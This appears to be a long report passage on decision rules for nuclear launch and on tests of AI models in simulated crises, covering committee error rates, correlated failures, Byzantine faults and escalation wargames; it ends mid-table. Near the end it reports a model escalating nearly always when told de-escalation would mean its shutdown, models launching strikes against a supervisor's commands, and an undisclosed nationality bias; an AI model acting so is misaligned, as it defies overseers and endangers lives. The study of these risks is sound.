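A majority rule makes each kind of error about one-seventh as often as a single judge, but it is not necessarily the best rule. Sah and Stiglitz proved that it is best when judges err equally often in both directions and approving every project unchecked would break even on average. Attack warnings don't meet the second condition, because nearly all of them are false. If 100 of every 10,000 warnings are real, requiring unanimity produces about one false alarm and 14 missed responses. A majority rule produces about 72 false alarms and one missed response, and letting any one judge act produces about 1,400 false alarms.

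On these figures, a majority rule beats unanimity only if a missed response is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. For a nuclear launch, a false alarm is probably worse than a missed response, because a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, while a country with surviving submarines can still retaliate after failing to launch on warning.

Adding judges can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed responses. If four of five such judges must agree, false alarms fall to 0.003 percent and missed responses to 2.3 percent, both lower than when all of three must agree. Sah and Stiglitz found that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of the committee, but more slowly. When judges err equally in both directions, it rises by about one for every two members added. A government that fears both errors may therefore do better to add judges and tolerate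 one dissenter than to require a small group to be unanimous, but only if the added judges err independently.

### When judges fail together

Requiring unanimity protects much less if a fifth of each judge's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a satellite fault that fools all three at once. Each judge still errs on 5 percent of false warnings, so testing them one by one would not reveal the problem. But in 1 percent of false warnings, the shared cause makes all three wrongly say yes. This raises the false-alarm rate under unanimity from 0.0125 percent to about 1 percent, roughly 80 times as high.

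The damage from coinciding mistakes depends on the decision rule. When two of three judges must agree, false alarms roughly double, to 1.5 percent. When any one judge may act, false alarms fall slightly, to 12.5 percent, because mistakes that coincide affect fewer warnings. Unanimity relies most on the judges being independent. Adding judges to a panel that must be unanimous doesn't fix this, because with ten judges false alarms stay at 1 percent while missed responses rise to 40 percent.

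Judges can also fail together when nothing is broken, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies an older result by Eckhardt and Lee to AI systems that write and check software. The chance that two parties both fail is the product of their error rates plus the covariance, a measure of how far they find the same cases difficult. Suppose half of all false warnings are easy, with a 1 percent error rate, and half are hard, with a 9 percent error rate. Each judge errs 5 percent of the time on average, but three judges who must all agree produce about three times as many false alarms as multiplying their average error rates would suggest. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

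Ghanem also argues that independence is a relation between two judges. An officer may be independent of one AI system but not of another. An officer who reads a system's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of that system, so an easy precaution is to have the officer write down a judgment first.

Statisticians often summarize the overlap with a single number, *r*, the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If every pair among *N* judges has the same correlation, the group is worth

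*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use this formula for groups of language models, and they measured a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of one model. At that level ten judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

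| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

The earlier formula for the error of an average holds only for independent noise. When the noise is correlated, the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance (the noise squared) divided by the effective number. Suppose ten AI systems estimate the chance of an attack, each with a bias of 20 points and noise of 10. If their noise is independent, the expected squared error of their average is 400 + 10 = 410. If the noise has a correlation of 0.7 between systems, it is about 473. Even an unlimited number of independent systems with the same bias would leave an expected squared error of 400, the bias squared.

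Averaging doesn't reduce the 400 because every system is biased in the same direction. A constant bias doesn't affect *r*, because *r* measures only whether errors rise and fall together. Three systems could pass a test for correlated errors and still all overestimate the chance of an attack by 20 points.

The effective number of judges can understate how much correlated errors weaken a unanimous rule. In the satellite fault example, the correlation between two judges' false alarms is only about 0.19, and the three judges are worth 2.2 independent ones. But false alarms under unanimity are 80 times more common than they would be if the judges were independent. The formula for the effective number is about averages, while a unanimous rule produces a false alarm only in the rare case when all the judges are wrong at once.

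### Participants who lie

In the models so far, the judges are honest. But a hacked AI system, a disloyal officer or a faulty machine might tell different colleagues different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many participants a group needs to cope with this. The US Army and its missile-defense command helped pay for the research.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

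Three participants can't guarantee this even if only one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports having heard "retreat." The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who did hear "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

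A fourth participant solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two honest reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same answer. In general, a group needs 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* traitors, which means four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. The number of messages grows much faster. With the paper's method, one traitor requires nine messages, two require 156 and three require 3,609. Computers can easily exchange 3,609 messages, but people on telephones could not.

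The limit disappears if participants can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. A lieutenant can no longer misreport the order, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof. Using digital signatures therefore takes fewer resources than adding participants, and it relies on the same kind of cryptography that Torges recommends for authenticating orders.

These results guarantee that the loyal generals will agree, but their decision may still be a bad one. Lamport and colleagues propose that the generals vote on what they have observed, and note that a few traitors can swing the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split. They argue that neither choice would then be bad. That may be reasonable for a siege, but when loyal officers are evenly split over whether missiles are coming, one of the choices may be catastrophic.

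The agreement rule needs its own protection against traitors. If a rule requires *k* of *n* approvals, *f* traitors can't start a strike by themselves as long as *k* is greater than *f*, and they can't block one that everyone else supports as long as *n* − *f* is at least *k*. A two-out-of-three rule prevents one traitor from doing either, provided nobody can tamper with the count. Even one traitor can block a strike under a unanimity rule, or start one under a rule that lets any one party act.

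### How redundancy can backfire

Engineers add backup parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails. After the September 11 attacks, experts were urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra protection can make a system less safe, and he gave three reasons.

Adding a part to a system can also add a way for everything to fail at once. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines in passages that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep the plane flying, but it can also explode and destroy the others, which he assumes happens in 40 percent of engine failures. If each engine fails on 1 percent of flights and the plane can fly on one engine, a single-engine plane crashes on 1 percent of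 flights, a two-engine plane on 0.8 percent, and a three-engine plane on 1.2 percent. Similarly, connecting one more AI system to the weapons network gives an intruder one more way in.

People also do less when they think others will do the job. Sagan calls this social shirking. Machines avoid it because a part works the same whether or not it has a backup. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, he describes how six nuclear-armed cruise missiles were mistakenly mounted under the wings of a B-52 bomber in North Dakota in August 2007. Nobody checked what kind of missiles they were, because everyone assumed that someone else would. The bomber flew to Louisiana and spent more than 24 hours on runways without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) adds the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because of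 upside-down switches that more than 100 reviewers had missed. Norman suspects that a smaller group of reviewers would have caught the fault, but one case can't show that.

The last reason is overconfidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, four senior managers at the contractor Morton Thiokol supported postponing the launch because cold might stiffen a seal in the booster. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold affected both. An official who approves a strike more readily because two others must also approve it would be making the same mistake. The Challenger case is disputed, since other researchers blame pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting risks that nobody had proved to be extreme.

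The weight Sagan's warning deserves depends on how strong these effects are, and there is little data on them. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) showed that the results depend heavily on one assumption about shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes more effective than it ever does in Sagan's model, and its effectiveness never falls to zero. Bunn thinks this is more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces. He also points out that a larger force can keep two people present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster.

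Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force from Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. Infiltrators among the guards, the common cause of failure in the simulation, were enough to make security fall as the force grew. Shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation uses no data from real guard forces, so it shows only that Sagan's argument is coherent.

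### The cost of delay

Adding officials to a decision takes time, and how much depends on how they work together. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish committees, whose members all evaluate a project at once, from hierarchies, where each level waits for the one below. If three officials need three minutes each to assess a missile warning, working in sequence uses nine of the ten minutes available. Working at the same time takes only three minutes and keeps them from copying each other. Discussion adds to the total. Six officials who each speak to the whole group for one minute need six minutes, but they need 30 if each must instead call every other official separately.

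When a decision has a deadline, delays can cause missed responses. Suppose each of the three judges has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in time, and silence counts as a no. Missed responses then rise from 14.3 to 37.5 percent under unanimity, but only from 0.7 to 5.7 percent when two of three must agree. Counting silence as a yes would reduce missed responses, but an enemy could then help start a strike by cutting a telephone line. In Lamport and colleagues' problem, lieutenants likewise need a default, and they retreat when no message arrives.

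Because of costs like these, Sah and Stiglitz don't expect any organization to be free of error. Enough independent judges would make mistakes extremely rare, but eliminating mistakes entirely would take an unlimited number of judges.

### What the models leave out

The simplest models do not include discussion. Judges who talk share their evidence, which usually makes each more competent but also makes their errors more alike. Discussion can also spread a bad argument. Judges in large groups may also put in less effort, so a judge's error rate can depend on the size of the group.

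People deciding as a group may not vote for what they believe, even when they all want the right answer. If a decision must be unanimous, a key-holder's refusal matters only when everyone else has said yes. A key-holder who realizes this may conclude that several competent colleagues have good reason to say yes, and turn the key despite personal doubts. If they all reason this way, the unanimous rule loses much of its protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people may not reason like this, and that many care about voting honestly.

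Most of these models also assume that a correct answer exists and that everyone wants to find it. The first assumption holds when the question is whether missiles are in the air, but whether to go to war over an island is partly a question of values, so no error rate measures how well a group answers it. The second assumption fails when a general is planning a coup. The general isn't making an error of judgment, so only the work on traitors applies.

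In these models, the choices are usually just yes and no. A real government can also ask for another radar sweep, put its bombers in the air or telephone the rival. A decision rule that is too slow for a launch decision may still leave ample time for these steps.

Finally, the error rates in the models are fixed, but a rival can change them. If a rival knows that three AI systems all rely on heat signatures, it can light decoy fires, and all three may then make a mistake on the day of the attack that each made 5 percent of the time in peacetime tests. The rival also reacts to the decision rule, for instance by striking early at a command system that looks slow. None of these formulas includes a rival, so none can establish whether an arrangement has crisis stability.

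## Tests of how single AI models decide in simulated crises

Formulas for group decisions treat each judge's bias as a known number, but researchers have to measure the bias of a real AI system. Because there are no past nuclear wars to compare with, they have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises and recorded their choices. The models lean in particular directions, which supports the claim that a single system would carry a bias into its decisions. But the direction can change with a deadline, a language or the name of a country, and some of the apparent bias is noise.

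### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time play all eight imaginary nations in a 14-day simulation. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored these by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models tested escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none clearly de-escalated over the two weeks. Some scores jumped unpredictably by more than half in a single turn.

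In the game that began without a conflict, nuclear actions made up only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions. But each simulation contained almost 600 actions, so GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first half of the game, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon help with targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so describing a cautious character may not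 be enough to make a system cautious.

### A nuclear tournament

In February 2026, Payne of King's College London published a much more detailed test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). The test used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

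Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, because both sides moved at the same time. It then announced a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne assigned each step a number, up to 1,000, but showed the models only descriptions in words. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. To imitate accidents, Payne gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen.

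Models used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for accommodating its opponent or withdrawing, which started with a minimal concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. All three models had this gap, so a military probably wouldn't close it by consulting all three.

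In other respects the models differed sharply. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

How far a model climbs the escalation ladder comes closer to measuring its bias than whether it wins. With or without a deadline, Claude's highest step in a typical game was about 850, a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2's was 175, which is nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

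In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Its opponent, Gemini, noted that GPT-5.2's threats went further than its actions and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose a large tactical nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets," and the accident rule turned that into full nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way, and only Gemini chose one deliberately.

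This matters for crisis stability because a rival that had studied the system in calmer conditions would have wrongly predicted its behavior. Stability also depended on which models faced each other. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

These are small numbers. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a swing in wins as large as GPT-5.2's about 6 percent of the time. The change in how far it escalated is stronger evidence that deadlines mattered. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as fear of a first strike, so something other than the deadlines may have contributed.

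### Biases that appear only under some conditions

GPT-5.2 leaned toward restraint in one kind of game and toward nuclear escalation in another, so its behavior doesn't fit the usual idea of bias as an error that always leans the same way.

Averages can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a system estimates the chance of an attack 20 points too low in exercises without a deadline and 20 points too high in exercises with one. If a military runs equal numbers of both, the average error is zero and the system looks unbiased. But every estimate is wrong by 20 points, so the expected squared error is 400. Testers will find the problem only if they think to vary the condition and then sort the results by it.

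Payne's explanation is that developers train models to prefer answers that human raters approve of, which rewards restraint. This training may set a high threshold for escalation rather than forbid it, and a model facing certain defeat can cross that threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this because the training details are secret.

The language a model works in can also change its recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. When the nuclear-armed country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93 percent of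 runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of a strike, which the prompt did not include.

Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language. That is weak evidence of a mistake, because the models were told to win and a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The change between languages is stronger evidence because the game was identical. An American and a Japanese headquarters could ask the same system about the same crisis and receive different advice.

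### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues introduced the largest test in December 2026, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers. Three of the seven researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and four at Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. The researchers have released the scenarios and answers, so others can check the results.

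Each escalation scenario offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that were nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

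This figure is not directly comparable to Payne's 95 percent, although it appears to show far more restraint. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, in which either side could cross the nuclear threshold on any of many turns and escalation won territory.

A model's behavior in a crisis also poorly predicted its answers to other nuclear questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of answers, but it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements in 69 percent. A military that tested a system only on crises might not anticipate the advice it would give officials preparing for treaty talks.

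The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had less effect, adding at most 8 percentage points to the share. The increase was statistically significant for only three models.

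Jensen and colleagues caution that the differences between countries are not necessarily bias. Pakistan, for instance, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, so a model that advises Pakistan to make more nuclear threats may reflect Pakistani policy. Someone would have to know the right rate for each country to call the difference an error.

### How much of this is noise

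All five runs of a model gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini. This is far above chance, since five random picks from five options would all match about once in 600 tries. If every prompt were equally hard, 43 percent would mean that each run gave the model's usual answer about 84 percent of the time. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

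An average rate can't show whether a model gives the same answer each time it runs a prompt or varies between runs. Two systems could each recommend a nuclear option 20 percent of the time. The first does so on every run for a fifth of the prompts and never for the rest. The second has a 20 percent chance of doing so on any run of any prompt. If officers run each prompt five times and take the majority answer, the first system's rate stays at 20 percent, but the second's falls to about 6 percent.

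DeepSeek seems closer to the second system, because 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts where its runs disagreed about going nuclear. Repeating prompts would do less to change Gemini's advice, because it was the most consistent model. Gemini also chose actual nuclear use most often. Majority voting can also increase nuclear recommendations. A system that recommends a nuclear option 60 percent of the time would do so 68 percent of the time after a vote of five runs.

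The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can measure noise and show that models lean differently from one another, but it cannot measure bias. In Payne's tournament, only the forecasts of an opponent's next move have correct answers. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by an average of 43 points on the ladder, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. Claude's errors averaged out to only 6 points, but its typical forecast was 85 points off, so nearly all of its error was noise and adjusting its forecasts by a fixed amount would not help much. A commander could correct for GPT-5.2's bias by adding 43 points to its forecasts, though perhaps not in a game with a deadline.

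### A small test of newer models

The newest models in these studies date from 2025 and early 2026, and there is little evidence on later ones. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), posted on a personal website in November, describes an informal test. In one scenario, a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American. It struck in 21 of 32 runs when they came from a fictional country and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian.

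National doctrine can't easily explain this result, because the number of lives and the rest of the wording stayed the same. That makes it a clearer case of bias than the differences in the benchmark. The model never mentioned nationality in explaining its choices. It gave moral arguments for striking in some runs and against striking in others, so an officer who read only the explanations would have missed the pattern. The bias did not appear in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and was weaker in Haiku 5.5.

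Fitoussi also had each model manage a minor naval incident. All five models de-escalated every time until Fitoussi added one sentence saying that de-escalating again would lead to their permanent shutdown. Grok then escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the others almost always still de-escalated. This is one writer's test of a few prompts, and others should repeat it before anyone relies on it. But the differences between models are much too large to be chance, and no ordinary crisis exercise would include the sentence that led Grok to escalate.

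### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two simple ways operators can try to make a system less likely to escalate. They reran the version of Rivera and colleagues' game that has no initial conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. They expected this model to escalate easily because its developers had given it little safety training.

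One method was to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the prompt of about 1,800 words. The table shows the average escalation score over ten simulations for each version.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
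| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to plan for de-escalation reduced nuclear actions from 0.08 per nation to none. The countries still escalated somewhat over the two weeks, but their escalation score on the last day was about 40 percent lower than without the instruction. Giving the model facts about escalation had little effect.

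Lowering the temperature, which is meant to reduce noise, also reduces the average score, probably because the scoring is lopsided. A random peaceful action lowers the score by 2 points at most, but a random nuclear one adds 60, so more randomness raises the average. Real crises are lopsided in the same way, which is a reason to reduce noise even in a system with no bias.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to settle that. It comes from one small model in a game without a deadline, so it can't show whether the instruction would have restrained GPT-5.2 on its last turn. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A system that never used force would score well on escalation even though it would fail to defend against real attacks.

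Models can also disobey instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes tests of 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and some models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

### One system to test and correct

These studies still point to an advantage of using a single system, because its operators can examine it before a crisis. They can test a copy of the system on all 9,514 questions, five times each, before anyone relies on it. No general would answer that many questions, and a different general might be on duty when the crisis came. Once the operators find a bias, they can correct it in every unit that uses the system with one change to the settings or the prompt. Correcting the same bias in thousands of officers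 would take years of training, with uneven results.

League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that simply repeating a test won't reveal a bias. Operators need something outside the system to compare it with, such as expert judgments, historical cases or another model. A military that used only one system would have to keep some of these sources to check it.

Correcting the system also requires someone to decide how readily a country should threaten nuclear force, which is more a political choice than a technical one. Whoever can make the correction can also make the system more aggressive. In Touchent's test, an added instruction that only specified which language to use raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. In a single-system design, the person who can edit the prompt is therefore a single point of failure.

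### How far a game can stand in for a crisis

Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat. This would help explain why none of Payne's models made a concession.

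League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the wargames leads AI models to escalate. In two versions of their own wargame, AI players on both sides could set their own goals, and they avoided war. In a third version, the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and let players make any move instead of choosing from a list. They propose running one model a few hundred times to distinguish between the possible explanations.

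If the goal caused the model's behavior, that would be only partly reassuring, because a military would surely give its system goals too, and a government might choose one like "settle the dispute on our terms." The games would then show more about how carefully people must write a model's orders than about its character.

The list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original list had not allowed.

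A model may not always reason about the crisis it is given. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A system that repeats history like this could do well in tests built on past crises but badly in a new crisis.

For reasons like these, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't prove it safe, and that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Jensen and colleagues' findings also hold only for the versions they tested, and Fitoussi's three Claude models behaved differently from one another although they came from the same developer. A military that relied on one system would have to repeat its tests after every update, using the same prompts, documents and deadlines its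 officers would have in a crisis.

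## Tests of whether several AI models correct each other

A government worried about one model's bias could add other models to catch its mistakes. This works only if the others don't make the same mistakes. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often separately built systems fail together, at first with programs written by people.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without consulting each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

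Six programs never failed, and even the worst got 99 percent of the tests right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

Some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone. For instance, three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Using two universities didn't prevent shared faults, which appeared in programs from both. Some supporters of the method disputed the finding. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

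A recent replication with AI coding agents had a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents that used 23 different models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

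Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide each test. This cut average failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound programs can outvote. But voting did not remove the mistake that many programs shared, and about a third of the groups still failed, on an average of roughly 416 tests each.

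None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the entry test ever failed. Using Codex alone would have worked better than voting across all the suppliers, but nobody could have known this before running the million tests.

The pattern also appears outside radar geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 coding problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88 to 91 percent. This was less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain when one model had written all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

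### The same wrong answer

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly offered ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

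How much this matters to a military depends on what it asks the models. If three systems each pick one target from a list of ten and the military strikes when two agree, a tendency to pick the same wrong target defeats the check. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack is under way, two systems that are both wrong always agree. The military then needs to know how often both are wrong at once, which the 60 percent figure doesn't measure.

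More accurate models made more similar mistakes. According to the study's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average on Helm gave the same answer in about 74 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Some of this similarity may be harmless. A good model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. Two very good models also have fewer chances to fail together. But a government that buys the best model from each supplier may get models that make unusually similar mistakes.

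Shared mistakes also make models poor judges of each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it had also given. It underrated more accurate models. An AI system reviewing another's target list could likewise approve mistakes that both systems make and reject correct entries that it had misjudged.

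Asking many models can be less accurate than asking the best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But if models with these scores had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Instead, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

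At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

### Ten copies and four families

In a prediction-market study, Begin and colleagues had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was true. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less than one copy working alone, at 70.2 percent. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did about as well as the market of ten. The ten copies were alike enough to be worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, but the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may make the copies seem more alike than they would be on other subjects.

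Much of the similarity came from preference optimization, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favor answers that raters prefer. In the largest model that Begin and colleagues examined, this stage raised accuracy from 68 to 78 percent but also raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75. Training that makes a model more accurate can therefore make its copies worse at checking each other. Making the answers more random reduced the correlation, but reducing it to 0.21 also cut accuracy to 62 percent.

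Mixing models worked better. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. Suppose two AI systems each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless warnings, and both must raise an alarm before the military responds. With these correlations, a copy of the first system would block about 30 percent of its false alarms, and a model from another family would block about 57 percent. A fully independent system would block 95 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlations come from small models answering quiz questions.

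### When the models talk to each other

AI systems in a headquarters might exchange arguments before they vote. Begin and colleagues compared their betting market with a debate among ten copies of an AI model, some of which were told to mislead the others.

| Honest copies out of ten | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
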